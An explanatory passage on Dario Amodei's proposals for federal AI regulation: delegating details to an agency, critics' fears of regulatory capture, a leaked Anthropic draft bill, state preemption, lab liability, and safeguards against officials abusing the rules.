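Legislation is slow, and Amodei warned in his June essay that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress spends on a bill. Early laws can also target the wrong danger, which is why Anthropic supported only transparency rules at first. Congress could reduce both problems by writing the general duty into law and letting an agency change the details, such as the length of the wait. The agency would need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the labs.

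Critics also worry that the rules would protect today's leaders. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a startup can. Scientific American reported that skeptics saw Anthropic's calls for a pause as a possible business strategy. Limiting the rules to companies near the frontier would spare most small developers, but a newcomer would face the costs just as it became a serious competitor. A required wait might have the opposite effect if it covered only models more capable than any already in use, because the leader would have to wait while its followers caught up.

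The labs could also shape the law to suit themselves. A draft of Anthropic's preferred federal legislation leaked before the latest proposals from its CEO, Dario Amodei. In a post reported on December 7, he conceded that the company should not have made it look like a finished bill and that its section on overriding state laws was too broad. He denied that Anthropic was backing away from strict regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

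Letting states go further than federal law would make this kind of influence harder, since a company would have to win over many governments instead of one. Amodei also wants people to be able to sue a lab that carelessly causes harm, even if it followed every rule. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points.

Officials could abuse the law too. An administration that tried to punish Anthropic over a military contract might also block its next training run. To prevent this, Amodei proposes a clearly defined process that rules out secret or arbitrary decisions, and companies could challenge the government's decisions in court. A merger would offer less protection, because the officials who decided whether a model was safe enough to train might also be responsible for finishing it before China finished its own.
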